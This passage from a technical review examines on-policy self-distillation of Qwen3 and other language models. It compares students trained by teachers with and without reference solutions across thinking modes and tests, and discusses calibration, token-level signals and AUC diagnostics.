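Here n is the number of predictions, and n_b is the number in bin b. The student taught by the teacher with the shortcut had an ECE 0.0086 higher, a little under one percentage point. This difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005 after correction for ten tests). ECE counts both underconfidence and overconfidence as errors, so it doesn't show which one caused the difference. Abbasi interprets the increase as overconfidence inherited from the teacher.

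An overseer who compared only macro-F1 in this ablation would wrongly conclude that the teacher's shortcut had no effect on the student. If a network operator lets the classifier act alone whenever it is at least 95 per cent confident, for example, a more overconfident student will make more mistakes that nobody reviews. A privilege ablation should therefore compare calibration as well as accuracy.

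A shortcut's side effects may not all be harmful. Abbasi had predicted that the student of the teacher with the shortcut would be worse at recognising traffic from services outside the 102. It was slightly better, scoring 0.020 higher on the standard measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

It isn't obvious why a privileged teacher should make its student overconfident. If the teacher's probabilities are accurate, their average over the privileged information is also accurate for a student who lacks that information. Temperature may be part of the explanation, because Abbasi's students learned from targets softened at temperature 4, and averaging softened probabilities doesn't give the same result as averaging the originals.

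Suppose the cue makes the teacher 99 per cent sure of one of two services, and the teacher is right 99 per cent of the time. Among connections that look identical to the student, the teacher favours service A 80 per cent of the time. The teacher's probability for A therefore averages about 79 per cent, which is accurate. But temperature 4 turns the teacher's 99 and 1 per cent into 76 and 24, so the softened targets for A average 66 per cent. A student that matches these targets perfectly will give A a probability of 93 per cent at the normal temperature, which is 14 points too high. Abbasi did not test this explanation, and the students in that study also trained partly on the true labels, which would reduce the effect.

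The experiment was limited to an artificial cue, one size of student and one week of validation data. But it isolates a case where the student never sees the cue, so the cue can influence it only through the teacher's soft targets. According to Abbasi, earlier work on shortcuts in distillation had left this case out.

For language models, the evidence on confidence is harder to interpret. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their confidence after each answer. They argue that a teacher with a solution or demonstration in its prompt has good reason to be confident, and that the student learns to express the same confidence without that evidence. In one test, privileged self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence on science questions from 90 to 97 per cent.

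Its accuracy rose more, from 31 to 49 per cent, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed. The gap narrows in all eight comparisons with the base models in Zhang, Peng and colleagues' table, although they write that privileged distillation widens it. They have better evidence of harm from a test in which Qwen3-8B had to use software tools. After training, the chance that a correct answer came with strictly higher confidence than an incorrect one fell from 40 to 9 per cent, largely because the model now gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 1.

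Even that can't confidently be attributed to privileged information. The teacher's demonstrations contained confidence scores near 1, which the student may have copied. Zhang, Peng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B using reinforcement learning without a privileged teacher. Its calibration error was 0.169 on science questions and 0.304 on tool use, compared with 0.157 and 0.298 for one of the privileged methods. Separating these causes would require training one student in the same way but without the privileged text, and another with the demonstrations unchanged except for their confidence scores.

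## Do the gains of language models survive when the teacher loses the solution?

When Zhao and colleagues introduced OPSD in January 2026, they always gave the teacher a worked solution, and they credited the solution with the students' gains. They reasoned that a person stuck on a problem can read the solution, work out why each step is there, and see where their own attempt went wrong. They expected a language model to do something similar, because explaining a correct answer should be easier than finding one.

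Their comparison with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the solutions, made this plausible. Fine-tuning lowered the average competition score of all three Qwen3 models, by between 1.3 and 2.6 points. Zhao and colleagues attributed the drop to the solutions' brevity, because the fine-tuned models wrote shorter responses. OPSD raised the scores using the same solutions, so it seemed a better way to learn from them. Its best scores were also higher than those of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each problem and rewards the correct ones.

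The gains were uneven, though. After 100 steps, Qwen3-1.7B had gained 5.4 points and Qwen3-4B only 0.2. The 4B model's reported peak of 63.6 per cent is 2.4 points above the base model, but it combines the best scores on each competition, which came from three different checkpoints (steps 25, 50 and 75). The best single checkpoint averaged 62.8 per cent.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the solution, because fine-tuning and GRPO differ from OPSD in much more than what the teacher is given. Later in 2026, several groups ran the missing control, OPSD with a teacher that isn't given the reference solution.

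### The original set-up without the solution

Li and colleagues stayed close to the original setup. They trained on the same collection of problems for 100 steps, with a thinking teacher and a student that answered directly in at most 1,024 tokens. They tested the students on four competitions, with thinking on as in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Averaged over three sizes of Qwen3, the base models scored 53.5 per cent, the students whose teachers had full solutions scored 56.2, and those whose teachers had none scored 55.4. The gain over the base models was therefore 1.9 points when the teachers had no solutions, compared with 2.7 points when they did.

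The results in that average differ widely between models. The table gives them for each model size, along with two other comparisons that used the same pairing of modes and tested with thinking on.

| Experiment | Base model | Reference-free | With reference | Reference contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | 34.0 | 41.0 | 40.8 | −0.2 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 62.3 | 60.9 | 63.0 | +2.1 |
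| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 64.1 | 64.3 | 64.8 | +0.5 |
| Shrestha and Tessier, Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | 64.4 | 64.5 | +0.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | 80.2 | 82.0 | 83.3 | +1.3 |

In Li and colleagues' experiment, the smallest model gained by far the most, and it made the full gain even when its teacher didn't have the reference solution. The 4B model was the exception, as its student scored below the base model when trained without the reference. With one training run per condition, a two-point difference on one model is weak evidence either way.

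Shrestha and Tessier's row nearly repeats Zhao and colleagues' result for Qwen3-8B, with different training problems. They found a gain of about two points on the same three competitions, and almost all of it remained when the teacher lost the solution.

The last row has higher scores because its test includes easier problems. The test problems come from AMPLE-MATH, the collection of 5,319 maths problems that Zhang and colleagues built for their six references with matching answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,536 of the collection's problems and tested it on another 384. These are the gains over the base model after 100 steps.

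| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Average length (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.80 |
| Another problem's answer | 13 | 1.67 |
| The answer | 13 | 2.41 |
| The central method | 76 | 2.15 |
| The steps in order | 284 | 2.80 |
| A polished solution | 526 | 3.10 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 841 | 2.54 |
| The complete reasoning trace | 4,916 | 2.38 |

Every student improved, including the one whose teacher saw a wrong answer. Showing the teacher a longer explanation did not reliably help the student more. The complete trace was over 300 times as long as the bare answer, but the student whose teacher saw it did no better.

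The evidence of a benefit is strongest for the polished solution. It added 1.30 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.20 to 2.41, but this gain was not significant after Holm's correction for the six comparisons. On the three outside competitions, measured at step 50, the student with the polished solution gained 4.9 points and the reference-free student gained 4.1. The student with the complete trace gained only 2.3, so the fullest reference seems to have reduced the gain on those problems.

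Zhang and colleagues also trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model from Hugging Face, and the reference helped more there. At step 50, both students had improved on the base model, and the one whose teacher had the complete trace was 2.0 points ahead of the reference-free student. By step 100, both were below the base model, but the student whose teacher had the trace had lost less. An experimenter who looked only at that student's final score would have seen that training had made it worse, and might have concluded that the reference was useless.

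### The same comparison with thinking off

OPSD students write their training responses with thinking off, so it is natural to test them that way too, as Shrestha and Tessier did in their main experiments. They trained the students on 10,000 problems from NuminaMath, a large collection of competition and forum problems, and tested them on MATH-500 (an easier set of 500 problems) and the three competitions. The table gives the average of the four scores.

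| Model | Base | Thinking teacher, no reference | Thinking teacher, correct reference | Direct teacher, mismatched reference | Direct teacher, correct reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.6 | 60.3 | 59.4 | 67.6 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.2 | 48.5 | 57.5 | 44.5 | 37.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.3 | 32.0 | 36.1 | 34.3 | 24.4 |

The gains here are much larger than in the thinking-mode tests. Qwen3-8B gained more than 24 points with a teacher that had no solution, and giving the teacher the solution didn't improve on that.

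The correct reference did help the smaller models. With a thinking teacher, it added about nine points for the 4B model and four for the 1.7B model. The paired intervals excluded zero on all three competitions for the 4B model, with differences of 14.8, 10.8 and 9.8 points, and on two of the three for the 1.7B model. These are the largest reference contributions that any of the four groups found with a thinking teacher, and they are too large to dismiss as noise from the choice of test problems.

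But even a nine-point contribution may not come from the mathematics in the solution, because the teacher also lost the accompanying advice and an example of a finished solution. Shrestha and Tessier didn't try mismatched references with a thinking teacher, so we can't tell from their results how much of the nine points a placebo would have produced.

The benefit of the reference solution also depended on the training problems. Shrestha and Tessier repeated the experiment with textbook science problems from MegaScience. Qwen3-8B's average on a mix of science and maths tests rose from 52.8 per cent before training to 60.7 when the teacher had the reference and 60.8 when it didn't. At 4B the reference gave no advantage, and at 1.7B removing it improved the scores on all three science tests. So model size alone doesn't determine whether the reference helps.

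The test mode can reverse a result for the same student. In SmolLM3, the complete trace's 2.0-point advantage at step 50 became a 10.6-point disadvantage when Zhang and colleagues turned thinking off. Their Qwen student with the complete trace was slightly ahead of the reference-free student with thinking on, but 10.8 points behind when both answered directly. The Qwen students that did best at answering directly also wrote longer responses, and the order reversed again when Zhang and colleagues graded only the first 4,096 tokens. The reference therefore changed, among other things, how long the student kept writing, and whether that helps depends on the test's token limit.

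### Solutions to other problems

Ichihara and colleagues tested whether the teacher's extra text has to match the problem. In three models, they compared ordinary OPSD with their placebo, which gives the teacher a different problem and its solution. The smallest model had a thinking teacher and was tested with thinking on, while the other two used direct answering throughout. The scores below are averages over the AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 mathematics competitions.

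| Model | Base | Right solution | Another problem and its solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.9 | 40.5 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.7 | 23.1 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4 | 31.1 | 41.4 |

For Qwen3-8B, the solution to the wrong problem roughly doubled the gain. In the last two columns of Shrestha and Tessier's table, the mismatched reference is also ahead, by seven to ten points at every size, even though its false label should have been a handicap. Two groups using different training data and prompts therefore found that teachers answering directly did better without the right solution. Both studies ran each condition only once, but the result has appeared in five pairs of runs.

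The teacher's extra text can be the same for every problem. Ichihara and colleagues put one algebra problem and its 204-token solution in every teacher prompt, and the student, Qwen3-4B, averaged 28.5 per cent. When they inserted a mistake that led the solution to a wrong answer, the student averaged 29.6 per cent. With a wordier version of the correct solution, it averaged 26.0 per cent. All three results are at least as good as training with the correct solution to each problem.

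They also tested whether the example has to come from the same branch of mathematics. Students training on algebra scored 57.4 per cent on held-out algebra problems when the teacher's examples were algebra, and 59.1 when they were geometry. Without one test problem on the border between the two subjects, the scores are 59.4 and 59.0. Some contexts left the 4B student worse than the base model, including the sum 1 + 1, the physics solutions, and a bare final answer to the student's own problem. With the final answer, which was correct, the student averaged 15.3 per cent over the three competitions.

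Shrestha and Tessier also report a result that fits poorly with the idea that useful content makes a useful teacher. On AIME 2024, the student trained with abstract hints scored 31.1 per cent, compared with 61.1 per cent for the student trained with full solutions, even though the hints seem ideal to learn from because they describe a method without giving away the answer. The prompt introduced the hint as a "reference solution", which may have confused the teacher. A bare answer did at least as well as the full solution on this test, the opposite of what Ichihara and colleagues found in the smaller model.

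Li and colleagues' altered answers test whether the answer has to be right at all. Student and teacher were in the same mode.

| Answer given to the teacher | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo-3-7B-Think |
|---|---|---|
| No training (base model) | 34.0 | 63.5 |
| Correct | 39.9 | 57.4 |
| Correct, in an equivalent form | 41.5 | 58.4 |
| Wrong by a fixed rule | 42.2 | 58.9 |
| Wrong at random | 40.8 | 56.9 |

OLMo-3-7B-Think is a reasoning model from a different family than Qwen. Training improved one of the two models by six to eight points and hurt the other by about as much, whichever answer the teacher had. Qwen did no worse when the teacher had randomly wrong answers than when it had correct ones.

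The right text did matter in at least one experiment. Zhang and colleagues replaced two of their references, the polished solution and the ordered steps, with texts of matching length from other problems. Qwen3-1.7B's scores fell by 1.95 and 2.15 points, and both differences remained significant after correction. Those students still finished 1.6 and 0.7 points above the base model, close to the 1.8-point gain of the student trained without a reference. This suggests that the right solution added about two points over a mismatched text, and that the mismatched text added nothing over having no reference.

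Ichihara and colleagues found no such loss in the same model, also with a thinking teacher. Their prompt warned the teacher about the example, which could explain the disagreement because it gave the teacher less reason to follow the example to a wrong answer. However, nobody has directly compared training with the two prompts.

### The thinking-mode explanation

If the solution isn't responsible for most of the gain in the original set-up, something else about the teacher must be, and the leading candidate is thinking mode. A student that answers directly can pick up a thinking teacher's habits, such as checking a step or trying again, without learning anything about the problem. If so, OPSD makes it easier for the model to use an ability it already has.

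Li and colleagues' tests of different mode pairings are the best evidence for it. Every teacher in the next table had the full solution, and each score is an average over the three sizes of Qwen3.

| Student in training | Teacher | Student in the test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Thinking | Thinking | 53.5 | 56.2 |
| Direct | Thinking | Direct | 15.8 | 19.6 |
| Thinking | Thinking | Thinking | 53.5 | 50.7 |
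| Thinking | Direct | Thinking | 53.5 | 36.6 |
| Direct | Direct | Direct | 15.8 | 15.2 |
| Thinking | Direct | Direct | 15.8 | 14.0 |

Only the students that answered directly under a thinking teacher improved. When a thinking student learned from a teacher that answered directly, the student lost 17 points in thinking mode and its responses became 26 per cent shorter. The solutions were available in all six rows, so the modes can explain why some scores rose and others fell, but the solutions can't.

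In thinking mode, every Qwen3-4B response contains the word "wait". Before training, 32 per cent of its direct responses did. That share rose to 47 per cent after training with a thinking teacher and fell to 18 per cent after training with a direct teacher. Both changes are in the direction the explanation predicts, though words like this are only a rough sign of deliberation.

The gains on tests with thinking off have a fairly simple explanation, which is that the model could already do better with thinking on. Before any training, Qwen3-8B scored 25.0 per cent on AIME 2024 when answering directly and 74.7 per cent when a flag in the prompt turned thinking on. Shrestha and Tessier's reference-free student, trained by a method that supplied no solutions, reached 63.6 per cent when answering directly, a large gain but still below what the original weights could do with thinking on.

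Results with thinking on are harder to explain this way, because the base model is already thinking. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two modes share parameters, so training direct responses towards a thinking teacher also strengthens the reasoning used in thinking mode. They point out that the gains were largest, with or without a reference, on problems that the base model had never solved in four direct attempts but solved 62 per cent of the time with thinking on.

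This fits the idea that training made an existing ability more reliable, but doesn't prove it. The test had equal numbers of problems in three groups, and the base model averaged 80.2 per cent overall, so it must have scored about 89 per cent on the other two groups. Those groups had much less room for improvement, whatever caused the gains.

Zhang and colleagues also had the student write long thinking responses during training instead of short direct ones, while keeping the teacher, references and test the same. By step 50, test performance fell instead of rising for all three references they tried in Qwen, and for the complete trace in SmolLM3. The benefit thus disappeared when the student and teacher both used thinking mode. However, the responses also became much longer while the training loss still covered only the first 1,024 tokens, so the change in mode may not be the only cause.

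### Did the students' predictions move towards thinking?

Shrestha and Tessier couldn't tell from scores what a student had learned, so they looked at its predictions token by token. They used the two parts of the teacher's signal described earlier: the effect of the reference (log T − log N) and the remaining difference between teacher and student (log N − log S). Each part is a list of numbers, one for every possible token at every position, and gives a direction in which training might push the student. The first is the reference direction, and with a thinking teacher, the second is the direction from direct answering towards thinking.

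They then took a fixed set of responses that the student had written before training, and recorded how training changed its log probabilities on them. Call this change Δ. The cosine similarity between Δ and a direction D is

$$\cos(\Delta, D) = \frac{\langle \Delta, D\rangle}{\|\Delta\|\,\|D\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of their sizes. The similarity is 1 if the student moved exactly in direction D, 0 if it moved at right angles to D, and −1 if it moved in the opposite direction.

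For Qwen3-8B trained on NuminaMath with a thinking teacher, the similarity was 0.60 with the thinking direction and 0.38 with the reference direction. Judging by these numbers, the student seemed to have learned mostly to think, but also to have learned something from the solutions.

A control experiment weakened much of that interpretation. Shrestha and Tessier kept the student's responses but gave the teacher a different problem, with that problem's reference, and recomputed both directions. The similarity with the reference direction was still about 0.33, so most of the 0.38 did not depend on the right solution and could reflect effects that any worked solution has on a teacher's predictions. The similarity with the thinking direction rose to about 0.67.

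The control weakens the claim about solutions more than it weakens the thinking-mode explanation. Knowledge from a solution should be specific to its problem, whereas a habit of checking one's work should appear on any problem. But a teacher that reads the answer to one question as if it belonged to another will also disagree with it in many general ways, and some of the similarity may come from those disagreements. Shrestha and Tessier conclude that the control doesn't establish thinking mode as the cause of the gains.

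A closer match with the correct reference also doesn't predict a better student. The correct reference raised the similarity by about 0.22 for Qwen3-4B on NuminaMath, where it also raised the score by nine points. It raised the similarity most, by about 0.40, for Qwen3-1.7B on MegaScience, where the reference-free student did better. An overseer who used similarity to judge whether a student had learned from its references would have been most confident where the references did harm.

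### Gains without a difference in mode

A difference in thinking mode can't explain all the gains, because some students improved when their teacher was in the same mode and lacked the right information. Qwen3-8B doubled its score in Ichihara and colleagues' experiment with thinking off for both models. Qwen3-1.7B gained almost seven points from randomly wrong answers in Li and colleagues' experiment, with thinking on for both.

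Ichihara and colleagues attribute gains like these to how a worked solution changes the teacher's behaviour. An example of careful mathematics in the prompt may lead even a direct-answering model to favour longer, more careful continuations, and the student then learns to do the same. This would explain why a single algebra problem, repeated thousands of times, worked as well as it did and the sum 1 + 1 didn't.

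Shrestha and Tessier's measurements suggest that a direct teacher does not work by bringing out the student's thinking mode. With a direct teacher, the student's predictions moved away from the thinking direction throughout training. Its probabilities also became much more concentrated on a few tokens, whereas a thinking teacher made them more spread out. The scores alone don't rule out thinking mode as the explanation, since the best direct-answering student averaged 58.6 per cent on the three competitions, below the base model's 62.5 with thinking on. The two kinds of teacher can produce similar scores, but they evidently do so by different means, and how the direct teacher does it is still unknown.

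Longer responses aren't a sufficient explanation either. Ichihara and colleagues cut off the saved responses at a range of lengths and graded them. For Qwen3-4B, the student taught with other problems' solutions scored higher than the ordinary OPSD student at nearly every length, and it wrote fewer tokens on average. For Qwen3-8B, the two students were level at short lengths, and the one taught with other problems' solutions pulled ahead only at longer ones.

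### How much is left for the solution?

Zhao and colleagues used a thinking teacher, trained the student on direct responses, and tested it with thinking on. In that set-up, the reference usually added zero to two points. Most of the gain in the smallest model, where OPSD worked best, didn't depend on the reference. Their explanation for the gains was reasonable in January, but the later controls don't support it as the main explanation.

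A student can benefit from a teacher that has the right solution. The clearest sign is the two-point loss that Zhang and colleagues found with mismatched references, because the length and format stayed the same. Li and colleagues found a smaller advantage of the same kind across five models from the Qwen3 and OLMo-3 families, with student and teacher in the same mode. When training responses were at most 256 tokens long, students averaged 50.5 per cent if the teacher had the full solution and 48.9 if it had an unrelated one. With 1,024 tokens, the averages were practically equal, at 48.6 and 48.5, and both were below those of the base models.

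That pattern suggests that a solution is most likely to help in the first few hundred tokens, perhaps because the student is still choosing an approach. But even there, the full solution's gain over the base models was only 0.9 points. The nine-point contribution in Qwen3-4B could be much more important, but testing it requires repeated runs and a third condition in which a thinking teacher receives mismatched references. If a student of that teacher scored near 57 per cent, the right solutions would have added almost nothing, and if it scored near 48, they would have added nearly all nine points.

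Nearly all of the evidence also comes from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which were small by the standards of 2026. Qwen3 is unusual in having a thinking mode and a direct mode that share one set of weights but differ so much in ability. A model that always thinks has no direct mode to improve, so a reference-free teacher would not improve it.

The tasks are just as limited. Most of the scores come from competition mathematics, often from the same 90 problems, and the main exception is Shrestha and Tessier's science experiments. Li and colleagues also trained models to write programs, but they always gave the teacher the solution code, so their coding results can't show whether the students' gains depended on it.

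## Where between teacher and student is the information lost?

A reference contribution near zero means that the solution added little to the student's score, but it doesn't explain why. The teacher might be unable to use the solution. It might use the solution to solve the problem but give no better advice on the student's text. The student might fail to learn from good advice, or might learn from it but not apply it when writing alone. Each failure needs a different remedy, and comparing scores before and after training doesn't reveal which one occurred.

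In an October 2026 audit at Meta, Qiu and Agarwal tried to find where the information is lost. They divided the solution's path from teacher to student into four stages: *Source* (can the teacher use the solution?), *Encoding* (do the teacher's token probabilities favour correct work?), *Transmission* (does the student learn from those probabilities, and does it need the solution?) and *Expression* (does a learned correction appear when the student writes freely?). They tested Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B, mostly with a thinking teacher.

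### Source: solving a problem and spotting an error

Qiu and Agarwal tested all three models in the way described earlier for Qwen3-8B. Each model had its own set of hard problems that it had always failed. The last three columns give the percentage of valid solutions.

| Model | Problems | Problem alone | Another problem's solution | Right solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 111 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 40.5 |
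| Qwen3-4B | 44 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 58.6 |

The mismatched solutions came from the same subject and had a similar length, so the improvement depends on having the right solution. In just over half of the improvements that a judge confirmed, the response copied steps from the solution without justifying them. On OpenThoughts, a second collection of problems, the response justified its steps in 35 of 40 confirmed improvements, so the amount of copying varies with the problems.

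In OPSD, however, the teacher has to work from the student's text, including its mistakes. Qiu and Agarwal took 50 responses per model that contained a verified error, cut each one off just after the error, and let the teacher continue. Given only the problem, the three teachers reached a valid solution in 48.5%, 66.0% and 63.0% of continuations. Given the right solution as well, they reached one in 74.5%, 88.5% and 88.5%. With a mismatched solution, their success rates were 7 to 15 percentage points lower than with no solution.

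A teacher can recover without finding the error, because it can abandon the student's attempt and follow the solution. To test error-spotting separately, Qiu and Agarwal cut each response off once before the first error and once after it, then had the teacher decide whether each beginning was correct so far. The table gives percentages without and then with the solution, for 200 pairs per model.

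| Model | Faulty beginnings flagged | Sound beginnings accepted | Both judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.0 → 25.5 | 56.0 → 65.0 | 9.5 → 13.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5 → 13.0 | 78.5 → 82.0 | 9.0 → 6.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.5 → 16.5 | 86.0 → 89.0 | 14.0 → 12.5 |

Even with the solution, the teachers missed about three quarters of the errors or more. The 8B teacher was right 52.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a teacher that accepted everything. Qiu and Agarwal counted responses without a readable verdict as wrong, which lowers the 1.7B model's figures in particular, since about a fifth of its responses had none. But with the solution, the 8B model gave a readable verdict 97 per cent of the time and still missed most errors.

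Zhao and colleagues had expected a model with the solution to identify where the student went wrong. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) cites earlier research showing that finding a mistake can take explicit reasoning, whereas an OPSD teacher writes nothing and only assigns probabilities. The lack of explicit reasoning could be part of the problem, but the problem remained in Qiu and Agarwal's test, where the teachers could reason at length before giving a verdict.

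### Encoding: do the targets favour correct work?

A teacher that can't report where an error is might still assign the wrong step a low probability. To check for this, Qiu and Agarwal paired a correct and an incorrect response to the same problem and measured the forward KL divergence between teacher and student over 512 tokens of each response.

Adding the solution increased the divergence in all 12 combinations of model size and thinking modes, so the solution does change the teacher's targets. With a thinking teacher, the increase was 0.058 to 0.076 on text the student wrote in thinking mode, but only 0.031 to 0.042 on its direct answers. The students trained on direct answers still made the largest lasting gains, so a bigger change in the targets doesn't necessarily lead to more lasting improvement.

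The change was largest on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe". For Qwen3-8B, with both models in thinking mode, the solution increased the divergence by an average of 0.27 on these words and 0.015 on mathematical tokens.

If the teacher disagreed most where the student was wrong, wrong responses would have a higher divergence than right ones. The AUC (area under the curve) measures how often that happens. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong response has a higher divergence than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing. After 100 training steps, the AUC with a privileged teacher was between 0.45 and 0.57, depending on the model and the student's mode. In none of the six cases could Qiu and Agarwal detect a difference from a teacher without the solution. (The solution had helped Qwen3-4B's direct answers earlier in training, by about 0.08, but this didn't last.)

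An average over 512 tokens could hide useful guidance from the teacher at one decisive token, so they also ran a more local test. They stopped a response shortly before an error and had the student write four different continuations of 128 tokens. One rule selected the continuation the student found most probable. The other selected the continuation whose probability under the privileged teacher most exceeded its probability under the student. The student then finished the problem four times from each selected continuation. Using the teacher's preference instead of the student's raised the success rate from 57.4 to 63.1 per cent for the 1.7B model, but only from 73.7 to 74.3 for the 4B model, and it lowered the 8B model's rate from 80.5 to 79.3.

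Only the first of these differences had an interval that excluded zero, and it did not appear again on a second set of problems. Before completing the 4B and 8B evaluations, Qiu and Agarwal decided to claim a general effect only if they found it in at least two model sizes, so they don't claim one.

Where the signal falls may matter more than its size. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares 16 forms of privileged information across three students and three sets of agent tasks. The teacher's gain from the information was an unreliable predictor of the student's gain. A measure of how well the teacher's disagreement singled out the student's mistaken steps predicted it better.

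### What the teacher disagrees about

According to Qiu and Agarwal's summary, *Privileged, but Biased* (Harne, Karkar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the reference solution pulls the teacher's predictions towards its own text, and that the training loss can fall while accuracy stays flat or declines. Suppose a student solves x² − 7x + 12 = 0 with the quadratic formula, but the reference factorises it. The teacher may give the student's next line a low probability because the reference doesn't contain it, even though the line is correct. This fits the finding in *One Teacher, Many Views* that two valid solutions can lead the teacher to quite different predictions.

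The signal is also very unevenly spread across tokens. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) measured it on competition mathematics with a version of Qwen3-4B and found that 3 per cent of the tokens accounted for 52 per cent of the signal. If those tokens are the wrong ones, most of the training effort is wasted. According to Harne and colleagues, much of the supervision falls on punctuation and common words such as "the".

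This is easier to check in programs, because working code can be separated from comments and docstrings. *Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* (2026) examines the position in each response where teacher and student disagreed most. In 45 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the setting, that position was unrelated to the program's logic, such as in a comment or docstring. The token there was the main cause of the program's failure in only 1.1 to 8.9 per cent of cases.

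But changing a token can help even when it isn't a mistake. When the researchers replaced that one token with the teacher's choice and let the student carry on, the student wrote a correct program 9.9 per cent of the time, compared with 13.3 per cent when the teacher wrote the rest. A comment that begins "sort the list first" can lead to different code from one that begins "loop over", even though neither comment affects how the program runs. Some of the 9.9 per cent may come from trying again, so the fair comparison is with how often the student succeeds when it restarts from the same position without the teacher's token.

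### Probability is not the same as value

*Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why even a well-informed teacher's preferences can mislead a student. For a possible next token v, given the problem and the response so far, the teacher's signal is the difference log T − log S described earlier. If both models use the same thinking mode, this difference measures how much the privileged text raises the model's log-probability of v. That differs from how much v changes the student's chance of success, which would be useful for the student to know.

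In one special case, a signal of this kind does rank tokens correctly. Suppose q₁ gives the probability of v among responses that go on to succeed, and q₀ gives it among those that go on to fail. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log\frac{q_1(v\mid s)}{q_0(v\mid s)} = \operatorname{logit} P(\text{success}\mid s,v) - \operatorname{logit} P(\text{success}\mid s)$$

where logit p means log(p/(1 − p)). A token that raises the chance of success from 50 to 80 per cent scores about 1.39, and one that leaves it unchanged scores 0. In practice, researchers replace q₁ and q₀ with the predictions of a model that has read a helpful text and a misleading one. Nothing guarantees that these match the tokens of real successes and failures.

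Nguyen and colleagues tested this substitute with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. For each of its responses, another language model wrote a helpful explanation and a plausible but wrong one. Each token's score was the difference between its log probability with the helpful explanation in the prompt and its log probability with the wrong one. On AIME 2025, the average score ranked right responses above wrong ones with an AUC of 0.505, which is about chance. A judge with the same inputs picked the better response about 94 per cent of the time, so the texts contained the relevant information, but it didn't carry over into the token probabilities.

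Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers reached 64.2 per cent on AIME 2025. Adding the token score lowered this to between 24.2 and 33.9 per cent across five versions.

The same check gave good results on biology questions, using Qwen3-8B and a teacher whose privileged text contained only the correct answer. With thinking off, the AUC was 0.92 and accuracy on 50 held-out questions rose from 31.5 to 58.3 per cent. With thinking on, the AUC was 0.81 and accuracy rose from 26.3 to 54.3 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues propose measuring the AUC before relying on the teacher's scores in training. The check takes few resources, but the two experiments differ in model, subject, privileged text and training method, so they are weak evidence that the AUC predicts success. A teacher given the answer will also score any response that states it more highly, which could raise the AUC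 even if its guidance on the reasoning were poor. The accuracy gains are relative to the untrained model, so they aren't reference contributions.

The two groups disagree about how much a bad AUC proves. Nguyen and colleagues consider a good AUC necessary for accurate token-level credit, while Qiu and Agarwal consider it a coarse diagnostic that useful training could fail. If each token's score exactly equalled the change it made to the chance of success, the scores in a response would add up to the outcome minus the starting chance. With a starting chance of 30 per cent, every right response would total +0.7 and every wrong one −0.3, so the AUC would be perfect.

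But scores can rank the options correctly at every position and still exaggerate the changes at some positions and understate them at others. Suppose one step in a correct response lowers the chance of success from 30 to 20 per cent and another raises it from 20 to 100. If the score exaggerates the first change tenfold and shrinks the second tenfold, the total is −1 + 0.08 = −0.92, although both scores have the right sign. An AUC of 0.505 therefore rules out accurate scores but not all useful ones. The training results are better evidence that these scores weren't useful.

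### Transmission: does the student need the solution?

Qiu and Agarwal used a thinking teacher to train students on direct answers. They gave the teacher either the solution or only the problem. The table shows average scores on five mathematics competitions after 100 steps, with thinking off. Each trained score is averaged over three runs.

| Model | Base (%) | With solution (%) | Problem only (%) | Problem-only lead (points) | 95% interval |
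|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.7 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 1.36 | −0.33 to 2.93 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.1 | 28.7 | 43.9 | 15.21 | 10.88 to 22.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.3 | 36.1 | 44.7 | 8.60 | 0.90 to 13.30 |

The interval for the smallest model includes zero. For the other two, the student did worse when the teacher had the solution than when it didn't. The 4B model still gained more than 12 points when trained with the solution, so comparing only its scores before and after training would have made the solution look helpful. Without the solution, it would have gained almost 28 points.

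The same pattern appeared when Qiu and Agarwal trained new students for about 16 passes over small sets of questions. On the five competitions, with thinking off, the 4B and 8B students gained 16 to 23 points if their teachers had only the problem and 6 to 11 points if the teachers also had the solution.

For Qwen3-4B, this contradicts Shrestha and Tessier, who found that the solution added about nine points. Qiu and Agarwal's result comes from three runs instead of one, so it is less likely to be due to chance. But the two groups used different training problems and tests, and nobody has yet shown which difference reversed the result.

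After 20 steps, the solution gave a lead of 1.0 to 1.9 points, but every student was below the base model, so the solution had only reduced an early loss.

With thinking on at test time, the solution helped the 1.7B student by 2.6 points (interval 1.2 to 3.5). The differences for the larger models were under one point.

It is unclear why giving the teacher a correct solution does harm. In a sample of hard problems, thinking models wrote responses about 40 per cent shorter on average when they had the solution. A teacher that predicts a short route to the answer may pass on less of the checking and retrying that makes thinking mode effective.

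### Making successes frequent, or making them possible?

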